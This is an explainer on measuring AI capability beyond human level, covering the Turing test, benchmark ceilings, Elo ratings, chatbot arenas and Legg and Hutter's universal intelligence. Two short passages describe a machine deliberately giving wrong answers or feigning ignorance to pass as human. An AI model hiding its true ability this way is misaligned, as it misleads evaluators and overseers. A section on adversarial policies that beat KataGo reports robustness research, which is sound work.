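# Intelligence measures without a human ceiling

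## What a human ceiling is and how a measure can avoid one

Researchers measure machine intelligence to compare systems and to see how fast they improve. For most of the field's history, they compared machines with people. A program played against a person, took an exam written for students, or tried to pass for a person in conversation, and the main goal was to do as well as people. Such tests are little use for comparing two systems that are both better than people, because they have a human ceiling, a limit at or near human performance above which scores no longer separate better systems from worse ones.

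Several measures are supposed to keep working above that limit. They include the Elo ratings used in chess, a mathematical definition of universal intelligence, ability scales based on task difficulty, tests of how efficiently a system learns a new skill, the length of the tasks a system can finish, an index that combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one number, and success on problems that no person has solved. Each of these still involves people at some stage, and how far above the limit it works depends a good deal on which stage that is.

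### The imitation game

The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, is also the clearest case of a human ceiling. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later researchers mostly use a version in which the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

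One of Turing's sample questions is a request to add 34957 to 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the reply is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Later in the essay, Turing explained why a machine might answer like that. An interrogator could unmask it by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, so a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. The best it can do is leave the judges guessing, and it has to hide any ability to add better than a person.

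Turing considered the objection that a machine might fail the imitation game because it thinks very differently from people. A man pretending to be a machine, he noted, would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Turing called the objection "a very strong one" but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well anyway. That reply is fair if the aim is to decide whether machines think, but it doesn't help rank two machines that both play well.

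A program can score higher than the human in the game, but such a score can mean little. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and in 36% without that persona. The persona doubled the score without giving the model any new knowledge or reasoning ability. Interrogators who based their verdict on a gap in a witness's knowledge were among the most accurate, and Jones and Bergen note that a modern model has to feign ignorance of things most people don't know, much as the machine in Turing's example answers a sum slowly and wrongly.

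### Three kinds of ceiling

The imitation game has a *reference ceiling* because its score measures likeness to people. A test also has one if it caps the score at a human result. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, an expert's version runs in 10 seconds, and the test gives one point to any version that runs in 10 seconds or less. A system that gets the time down to 9 seconds then gets the same score as one that gets it down to 1 second.

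Tests of AI agents, systems that carry out work in many steps with software tools, often use a pass mark. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, measured how much information this discards. They took published runs of ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with a continuous score, and regraded them as pass or fail against the median human contestant. That contestant's result served as the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Nearly half of all the runs beat it. The ten best models fall into three statistically distinct groups when compared by contest score, but form a single group when graded as pass or fail.

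The obvious repair is a higher bar, and on the same tasks it mostly moves the problem. With the bar at the contest winner's result, the newer models split into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 score zero on every task. Dong and colleagues prefer to keep the human result as a marker and leave room above it. For a quantity J that a system should make as large as possible, such as a speedup, they compute

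score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

where J_base is a baseline and J_ref the human or expert reference. If the baseline is the program's original speed and the expert doubles it, a system that also doubles it scores 1, and a system that makes the program four times as fast scores log 4 / log 2 = 2. The score stops at 3, to keep any single task from dominating the average. That is another ceiling, admittedly, though only 4% of the ALE-Bench runs reached it. A more serious restriction is that the task needs a quantity to improve. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, only 18 compare a quantity with a threshold.

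When a task has a right answer, no answer can score higher than a correct one, so a test made of such tasks can't separate systems that solve all of them. Suppose two systems both score 100 out of 100 on an arithmetic test, but one solves two of ten research problems and the other solves nine. The arithmetic test has an *item ceiling*, meaning that it contains no tasks hard enough to separate the two systems.

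A test's practical maximum can be below 100%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, covers subjects from history to genetics. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. From 2024 on, the leading models all stayed between 88% and 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU had reached saturation, meaning that the best systems scored so near the maximum that the test no longer separated them.

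Reaching human level on a benchmark is different from saturating it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another. They rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, using an index that compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected measurement error. A benchmark can therefore also get a high rating when the top models are stuck together at a low score, a condition they call stagnation.

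So the hardest usable tasks set an item ceiling, which need not be at human level. It tends to be near the level of human experts because experts write the tasks. In the economic model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a task separates leading systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. An examiner learns nothing about those systems from tasks that are much easier or that every system fails. The model assumes that the cost of writing suitable tasks rises ever more steeply with difficulty, since fewer and fewer people can write them. This is plausible for questions that an expert has to invent and solve, but some tasks can be built backwards. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) generates a sequence from a hidden rule, so the examiner has the answer without needing the ability to work it out.

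A *grader ceiling* arises when the grader cannot tell better answers from worse ones. For example, two systems might each submit ten proofs. Three of the first system's proofs contain an error too subtle for the grader to notice, and the second system's contain none, so both systems get 10 out of 10. Neither harder problems nor a more generous scoring rule would help.

Automatic marking can have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to repair faults in real software and runs tests on each repair. Dong and colleagues report that, for the median agent among the top 30, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that the original tests had passed. Under the original marks, the leader and the agents statistically indistinguishable from it made up 23 of those 30. The corrected marks cut that group to five. Neighbours in the ranking were still tied, so the stricter tests recovered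 only part of the order.

The judges in an imitation game are graders, and their limits can be mistaken for a quality of the machine. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of short written answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and in some trials asked which was the machine's. They scored the judges by sensitivity, where 0 means guessing. People scored 1.36 against GPT-4 but 0.77 against the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.09 when it judged its own answers paired with human ones. GPT-5's answers still contained detectable clues, because a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors told them from human ones about 92% of the time.

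In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a possible "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably write questions for the best systems, confirm the reference answers or judge whole solutions. They argue that people may still be able to check one alleged error at a time.

### Rankings, differences and ratios

A measure without any of the three ceilings can still yield numbers that mean less than they seem to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). An ordinal scale gives only order. The hardness scale for minerals is ordinal, so any renumbering that keeps the order would serve as well, such as changing 1, 2, 3 to 1, 10, 500. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but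 the zero is a convention. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 degrees, because the ratio changes when the same temperatures are given in Fahrenheit, as 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one length is twice another. Stevens thought that intelligence tests use ordinal scales intended to approximate interval scales.

Different claims about AI progress require different kinds of scale. A ranking is enough to support the claim that one system is better than another. A claim that progress sped up from one year to the next requires an interval scale, because it compares two differences. A claim that one system is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale, which includes a definition of zero capability.

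Percentages don't meet that standard, because the ratio between two scores depends on which questions are in the test. If one system answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 40, the first score is twice the second. But if 30 of the questions were easy and both systems got them right, removing those 30 would leave scores of 50 and 10, and the first would be five times the second.

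### The logistic success curve

To get from right and wrong answers to something nearer an interval scale, several measures use one formula, which AI researchers borrowed from educational testing. The logistic success curve is an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success from the gap between a system's ability A and a task's difficulty D:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

Here e is about 2.718 and k sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the example of an agent of ability 4, which has a 0.5 chance of succeeding on a task of difficulty 4. With k = 1 and ability two units above difficulty, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88.

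The curve also shows how an item ceiling arises. If two systems have abilities of 6 and 8, again with k = 1, their chances of success on tasks of difficulty 0 are 99.8% and 99.97%, so both will usually score 100 on a test of 100 such tasks. On tasks of difficulty 7 their chances are 27% and 73%, so a short test separates them easily. When a system gets every task right, the curve fits better the higher its ability is set, so the results put a lower limit on its ability but no upper one.

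Elo ratings use the opponent's rating as D, and measures of task length use the logarithm of the time people need for the task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of many models. Only the gap A − D enters the formula, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero by convention. Percentage comparisons between abilities are therefore misleading, because they depend on that choice. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 66% higher, but adding 10 to both scores would reduce the advantage to 9%. The difference would still be 1.05. Even differences depend on the assumption that one number can represent a system's ability, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot do so fully.

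### People in the formula and people in the test

The logistic formula doesn't refer to human beings, but a scale built on it still depends on them if people wrote the tasks, chose which ones to include and prepared the answer key. The tasks may also stop at human level. Esposito and Zhang point out that the hardest questions in benchmarks generally depend on the judgment of a small number of experts, whatever the scoring rule. A formula can also include a human result without imposing a ceiling, because the result may only set the unit. The graded score of Dong and colleagues assigns the value 1 to a human result and still separates systems well above that value.

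Reading the formula is therefore not enough to find a measure's ceiling. Four questions get further:

- What is the unit? Percentages, rating points, bits and hours of human work support different claims, and few of them support ratios of ability.
- Where do the tasks come from? A list that people wrote once will run out sooner or later. Opponents that improve too, or a procedure that generates harder tasks on demand, may last longer.
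- Who can check the answers? The rules of a game settle who won, however strong the players are, while an essay needs a reader who can tell a good one from a better one.
- What would a score far above the human one mean? In the imitation game it describes a machine that strikes people as more human than a person does. In chess, where engines outplay every human champion and still differ in strength among themselves, it predicts who will win the next game.

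## Elo ratings in chess and Go, past the best human players

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed his rating system to predict the results of chess games between people. It works the same way for two beginners, two world champions or two programs.

### The formula and the update

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

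E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The Elo formula is the logistic success curve with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. A player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91, which is equivalent to odds of 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

After a game, the rating moves towards the result:

new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

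S_A is the actual score, and K sets how fast ratings change. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses K = 10 for its strongest players. At K = 10, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains 0.9 points for a win, loses 4.1 for a draw and loses 9.1 for a defeat. A player whose results match the predictions keeps the same rating on average. People who test chess programs usually compute all the ratings at once instead of updating them after each game, choosing the set that best fits the whole record of games.

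Large Elo gaps are hard to measure directly. A gap of 2,000 points means odds of 100,000 to 1, so the weaker player should score about one point in 100,000 games. A match of 1,000 games between the two would almost certainly end 1,000–0, and so would a match across a gap of 3,000 points. Testers therefore need a chain of intermediate players. If each player is 400 points above the next, the odds at each link are 10 to 1, and over five links they multiply to 100,000 to 1, even though the players at the two ends never meet.

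Random errors grow slowly along such a chain. If each link has a standard error of 10 points, the total over five links has a standard error of about 22. But errors in the same direction at every link add up in full. If the formula overstates each gap by 20 points, the total is 100 points too high, and no match of practical length between the first and last players would reveal the error.

### Champions and engines today

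ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, at 2804 in December 2026. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind, which gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.52 against either.

The best chess programs, or engines, are rated roughly 1,000 points above the best human players. Computer Chess Rating Lists, or CCRL (2026), ranked Stockfish 17.1 first on its blitz list in May 2026, with a rating of 3792. CCRL computed the ratings from almost two million games among 2,782 programs. Stockfish's rating is 988 points above Carlsen's, so he would be expected to score about one point in 300 games against it.

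That prediction has little support, because the two pools are not comparable. FIDE's classical ratings come from hours-long games between people, while CCRL's blitz ratings come from games between programs, with two minutes a side plus one second per move. The zero point of each list is also a convention, so adding 300 points to every CCRL rating would increase Stockfish's apparent lead over Carlsen by 300 points. Engines are certainly stronger than people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and engines have improved enormously since. To measure how much stronger they are, someone would have to link the pools through intermediate opponents, such as an engine with so little thinking time that grandmasters could regularly score against it.

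The AI company DeepMind tried to rate people and programs on one scale in Go. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at the company reported a rating of 5185 for AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the game only by playing itself. An earlier version, AlphaGo Master, was rated 4858. The version that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3739, and the one that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3144. Silver and colleagues included the results of both human matches in the calculation because games between related programs would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high.

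Match results support some of these ratings. The 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master predicts a score of 87 out of 100, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with longer thinking time. There was much less evidence connecting the scale to human players. Fan Hui lost all five of his formal games and Lee Sedol lost four of five. Those ten games were the only ones against humans behind a scale that extended more than 1,400 points above the version that played Lee.

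### Draws and perfect play

An Elo scale has no highest number, but a game can have a best possible way to play. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, a perfect player can beat only opponents who make mistakes, and stronger opponents make fewer of them.

Suppose a perfect player beats an engine in one game out of ten and draws the other nine. The perfect player scores 0.55, a lead of only 35 Elo points. If the engine improves until it loses one game in a hundred and draws the rest, the lead shrinks to about 3.5 points. This limit is much like an item ceiling, with opponents as the items, except that it lies at perfect play and no test designer can raise it.

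Top engines already draw most of their games. Schröder, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, reports 27,000 test games in which Stockfish 18 won 8,829, drew 16,773 and lost 1,398. It won 916 games against the older Stockfish 15, drew 1,942 and lost 142. With each draw counted as half a win, that is a score of 62.9%, or a lead of about 92 Elo points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 324 points, so the way draws are counted has a large effect on how much progress the ratings show.

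Developers partly get around this problem by starting test games from unbalanced openings, often with an advantage worth about a pawn to one side. Each pair of engines plays the opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. An engine that can win with the better side and draw with the worse one takes a lead that it would not get from the normal starting position. Two perfect players would still tie, since each would get the same result with the same colour. Go normally has no draws, because White receives a bonus that includes half a point, but two perfect players would still win one game each if they swapped colours.

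Engines are also used to rate human players. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth rated players by the quality of their moves, not by their results. An engine evaluated the alternatives in each position, and a statistical model estimated how strongly a player favoured the better ones. Regan and Haworth then used games by players with known Elo ratings to convert this estimate to the Elo scale.

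ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026) rates players by analysing each move in their recent classical games. In November 2026, Javokhir Sindarov led its list with 2898, while his official Elo rating was 2778. Denis Lazavik, with an Elo rating of 2636, ranked eighth, one place above Caruana, whose Elo rating was 2784. Some of the difference between the two systems may be noise, since the interval around Lazavik's move-based rating runs from 2811 to 2903.

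A rating based on an engine's marking of moves has a reference ceiling at the engine's own level, because the method counts a move better than the engine's as a mistake. This hardly matters for rating people, who rarely find better moves than a modern engine, but it means the method can't show whether a new engine is better than the one doing the marking.

### A rating belongs to its pool

The same program can have very different ratings on different lists. Stockfish 17.1 had 3792 on CCRL's blitz list for ordinary chess. CCRL (2025) gave it 4081 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In August 2026, CCRL reported a rating of 3797 for it in a version where each side has its own shuffle. Its successor, Stockfish 18, had 4103 on the Fischer random list in February 2026 and 3827 in July on the list for Chess324, a shuffled variant in which the kings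 and rooks stay on their usual squares. The lists differ in opponents, starting positions and zero point, so the drop from 4103 to 3827 does not mean that Stockfish 18 became weaker.

Rating lists can differ in the gaps between engines as well as in their zero points. On the Chess324 list, Stockfish 18 was 6 points ahead of the engine Reckless 0.9.0. In Schröder's test it scored about 54.5% against a development version of Reckless 0.90, which implies a lead of about 32 points. Part of the difference may come from the versions, which were not identical, but opening positions and thinking time also affect how often the better engine wins. A 100-point gap means the same expected score in every pool, about 0.64 for the higher-rated player, but not necessarily the same difference in skill. Elo ratings are therefore an interval scale only in a limited sense.

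Human ratings are also hard to compare across years. According to ChessBase, Carlsen's rating is at its lowest since November 2010. He may be playing worse than he did then, or the other players may have improved. The rating can't distinguish the two, because if every player improved equally, all the ratings would stay the same. Programs are easier to compare because testers can keep an exact copy of an old version in the pool and have it play the newest one, as Schröder did with Stockfish 15.

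### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Rating each player with a single number works only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats B will also beat everyone whom B beats. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, so the formula wrongly predicts an even score for every pairing. Elo ratings capture only the transitive part of a game, but *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most real games as hybrids that also have a cyclic part.

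Cycles also make an average score depend on which players enter. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), David Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrate this with duplicate players. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. In a tournament where everyone plays everyone, all three average 50%. If a second copy of C enters, B rises to 66% because it now has two opponents it usually beats, and A falls to 34% because it has two it usually loses to. B now appears to be the strongest, although no program has become better or worse.

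Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a remedy. It scores each player against a weighted mixture of players. The weights form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no single player can beat the mixture on average. If there are several equilibria, the method picks the one that spreads the weight most evenly. The two copies of C then share the weight that one C had before, and all the players come out equal again. If one player beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the method rates the others by how they do against it.

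This solves the problem of duplicates but makes the ratings depend heavily on a few top players. It is also hard to extend. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that finding such an equilibrium becomes computationally intractable when a game has more than two players or when one side's gain is not the other's loss. Another proposal by Balduzzi and colleagues, multidimensional Elo, keeps the ordinary rating and adds more numbers for each player to describe the cycles. It predicts results better in cyclic games, but it no longer gives a single ranking because each player has several numbers.

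Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that cycles become rarer as players get stronger. They compared real games to a spinning top, with many styles and cycles in the wide middle and few near the point where play is best. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) looked for this shape in records of chess games, with players grouped by rating, and found it under two measures of strength. If the pattern holds generally, a single rating should describe the strongest players better than it describes average ones, which matters for measuring capability above human level.

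### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a cycle involving KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. KataGo had seemed to be well inside the region where cycles are rare. Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call an adversarial policy, solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo.

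Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, so both sides improve together, but here only the adversary learned. During its search, it could query KataGo's neural network for likely replies, though it had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the adversary won all 1,048 games. When KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, the adversary won 72%.

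The adversary beats KataGo without playing Go well. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo doesn't respond to the threat in time. Amateurs can easily see the danger, and most of them beat the adversary, even though KataGo beats professionals.

No single Elo rating for the adversary fits these results. A rating above KataGo's would imply that it easily beats amateurs, and a rating below the amateurs' would imply that it almost never beats KataGo. In a large pool where few opponents know the trick, losses to the adversary would hardly lower KataGo's rating, and KataGo would stay near the top. Its rating would still predict its results against ordinary opponents well, but would be of very little use for predicting its results against the opponent most able to exploit its weaknesses.

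People can also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author, studied the adversary's games and learned to copy them. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer during play, a result that was practically impossible according to any earlier rating.

The cycle passes through a very weak player, so strong players may still rank neatly among themselves. But it does show that a player can be far above the human champions on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove this weakness: training on positions taken from the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each learn from the other, and a different type of neural network.

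The first two defences largely stopped the attacks that the defender had seen in training, but new attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks used the ring with changes that a human player would barely notice. After nine rounds of attack and defence, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of its games at a moderate search setting. More search made the defended programs harder to beat. Because the third defence also failed, the older network design cannot be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that trains only against itself may never discover what it overlooks.

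### Chatbot arenas: the same formula with a human judge

Chatbot arenas use the same kind of formula, but a human vote, rather than the rules of a game, decides the winner. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The organisers fit ratings to all the votes at once. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

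An arena doesn't run out of questions, because visitors can bring harder ones every day, but it does have a grader ceiling. If one model's answers are always better than another's, but voters notice this in only one comparison out of ten and otherwise choose at random, the better model wins 55% of the votes. That gives it a lead of 35 Elo points, the same as for the perfect chess player who draws nine games out of ten. If its answers improve further in ways that voters don't notice, the lead stays at 35.

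Voters also respond to things other than quality. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the arena, introduced a style correction that adjusts the ratings for an answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and list items. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes corrections for two more biases, which the organisers found that year in votes collected partway through conversations. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Such corrections remove known biases from the ratings, but they can't make up for voters lacking the information to tell which answer was right.

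Arena's organisers acknowledge that votes may not reflect whether an answer is true, because checking claims by hand is slow. In July 2026 they added an optional ranking that combines votes with an automatic fact check. Software splits each answer into single claims, AI agents search the web for evidence on each claim, and the answer whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins the comparison. The organisers checked more than two million claims this way. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factual accuracy rose, and vote scores had only a weak positive correlation with accuracy scores.

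That finding doesn't mean voters prefer false answers. A model that gives noncommittal answers makes few errors but is of little use, and a long, informative answer has more chances to contain an error. But the finding does show how much the votes fail to measure. One reason Arena gives for the new ranking is that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. Where that is true, the fact-checking system's knowledge sets the ceiling instead of the voter's. The fact check covers only claims that a web search can settle, so it would miss a subtle flaw in a new mathematical argument.

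#### The "Leaderboard Illusion" dispute

An arena rating also depends on who can enter, how often, and with what preparation. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models in the arena. Their main finding was that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased variants at the same time and could then choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models.

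Choosing the best of many measured scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models are each rated with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will by chance be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to the votes and questions, which companies can use for training. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. In their experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from arena questions. They also found that the arena had silently retired 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models had only 47. Retirements matter because the ratings compare many models indirectly,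 through their results against other models, and removing those other models makes the comparison harder.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena calculated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by about 11 points, and that the advantage would vanish as new votes came in after release. It attributed the much larger effect in *The Leaderboard Illusion* to a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed.

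The organisers are right that fresh votes remove the part of the gain that is due to luck, but fresh votes don't remove a gain that comes from fitting a model to the voters' taste. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry, for example, was a special version tuned for human preference, and in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the organisers complained that Meta should have made this clearer. But the news site The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people. That is a fair defence of the arena as a measure of what people like. The arena is a much weaker measure of capability beyond human level, because a model can improve its rating without getting better at anything voters can't judge.

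#### Present practice

The arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that was tested anonymously has a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes after release. Arena publicly lists retired models, and its score calculation corrects for some models taking part in more comparisons than others. It now also shows the range of ranks each model could have, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

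Singh and colleagues had asked for two stricter rules: a fixed limit on private variants (they suggested three at a time) and publication of every result. The arena adopted neither. Providers may still test several variants and withdraw a model before the test is complete, and they receive the results privately.

The organisers no longer use pairwise votes as the basis for ranking agents that carry out long tasks. Arena (2026) assigns models at random to real working sessions. At its launch in June 2026, the ranking combined five signals from these sessions. Three came from the user: whether they marked a task as successful, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted a correction. The other two counted technical failures, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. A user can often tell whether a program runs without being able to write it, so the grader ceiling is higher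 than in a vote on two essays. But the user may approve a program with a hidden security flaw, and the technical signals would not catch it if every command ran without an error.

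## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

An Elo rating measures strength at one game, relative to its other players. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted one number for ability at every kind of task, without opponents or human judges. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what expert definitions of human intelligence have in common and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

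### From a phrase to a formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever the agent acts on. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, then sees the coins and gets a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may pay better, and a good agent will discover this by playing.

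The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the score, and π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
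- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

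A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print them in a loop. A long string of random digits almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

Because total reward is capped, Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, and another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get. With a cap on the total, the rewards in each environment must eventually shrink or stop, so the environment itself determines that weight.

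The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark as wrong.

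Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. A very complex environment is still easy if the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does.

### A maximum that no machine reaches

Some superhuman systems score badly on this measure. Deep Blue earned a very high reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a much simpler program would score higher if it kept a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation and tried a random action 10% of the time. It can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue could do nothing.

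The formula contains no human result, so human performance does not set a ceiling on the score. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but pointed out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might do about as well as people.

Universal intelligence has a maximum, which is achieved by AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. Apart from a technicality about the total weight, an agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in an environment drawn at random, with simpler environments more likely. AIXI maximizes this expected reward by using the weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in, updating those beliefs after every observation, and then choosing the action with the highest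 expected total reward over all possible futures.

Suppose AIXI is considering only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the simpler one. Suppose also that the complex environment was certain to produce each observation so far, while the simple one had a one-half chance of producing each. Each observation then halves the odds in favour of the simple environment. The odds are even after three observations and 128 to 1 in favour of the complex environment after ten.

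No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that ordinary programs can get as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes, for example by storing its first million actions in a table. So for any computable agent, a better one is possible.

The maximum is also below 1, because E includes an environment that never gives any reward, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Since the scale is bounded, a long series of improvements must eventually bring smaller and smaller gains in the score. A difference of 0.01 always stands for the same amount of expected reward, but gaining the last 0.01 may take far more ability than gaining the first. Universal intelligence is therefore an interval scale of reward rather than of ability.

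### The case against the Turing test

Legg and Hutter wanted to replace tests that compare machines with people. They describe the Turing test as a test of humanness rather than intelligence. Its results also depend on the judges. In one contest, a judge mistook a human participant for a machine, explaining that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

A pass-or-fail test was also of little use to researchers in 2007, when no program was close to passing an unrestricted version. Universal intelligence can distinguish between even very weak agents. Legg and Hutter argue that a program that learns from its last two steps scores higher than one that uses only the last step, and that one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still.

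Legg and Hutter rejected IQ scores for a different reason. An IQ gives a person's position within a population. Some machines may be many orders of magnitude better than others. The population of machines also changes with every advance in technology, which would change a machine's score relative to the others. Universal intelligence depends only on the agent, the set of environments and the reference machine.

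### A different reference machine can reverse the ranking

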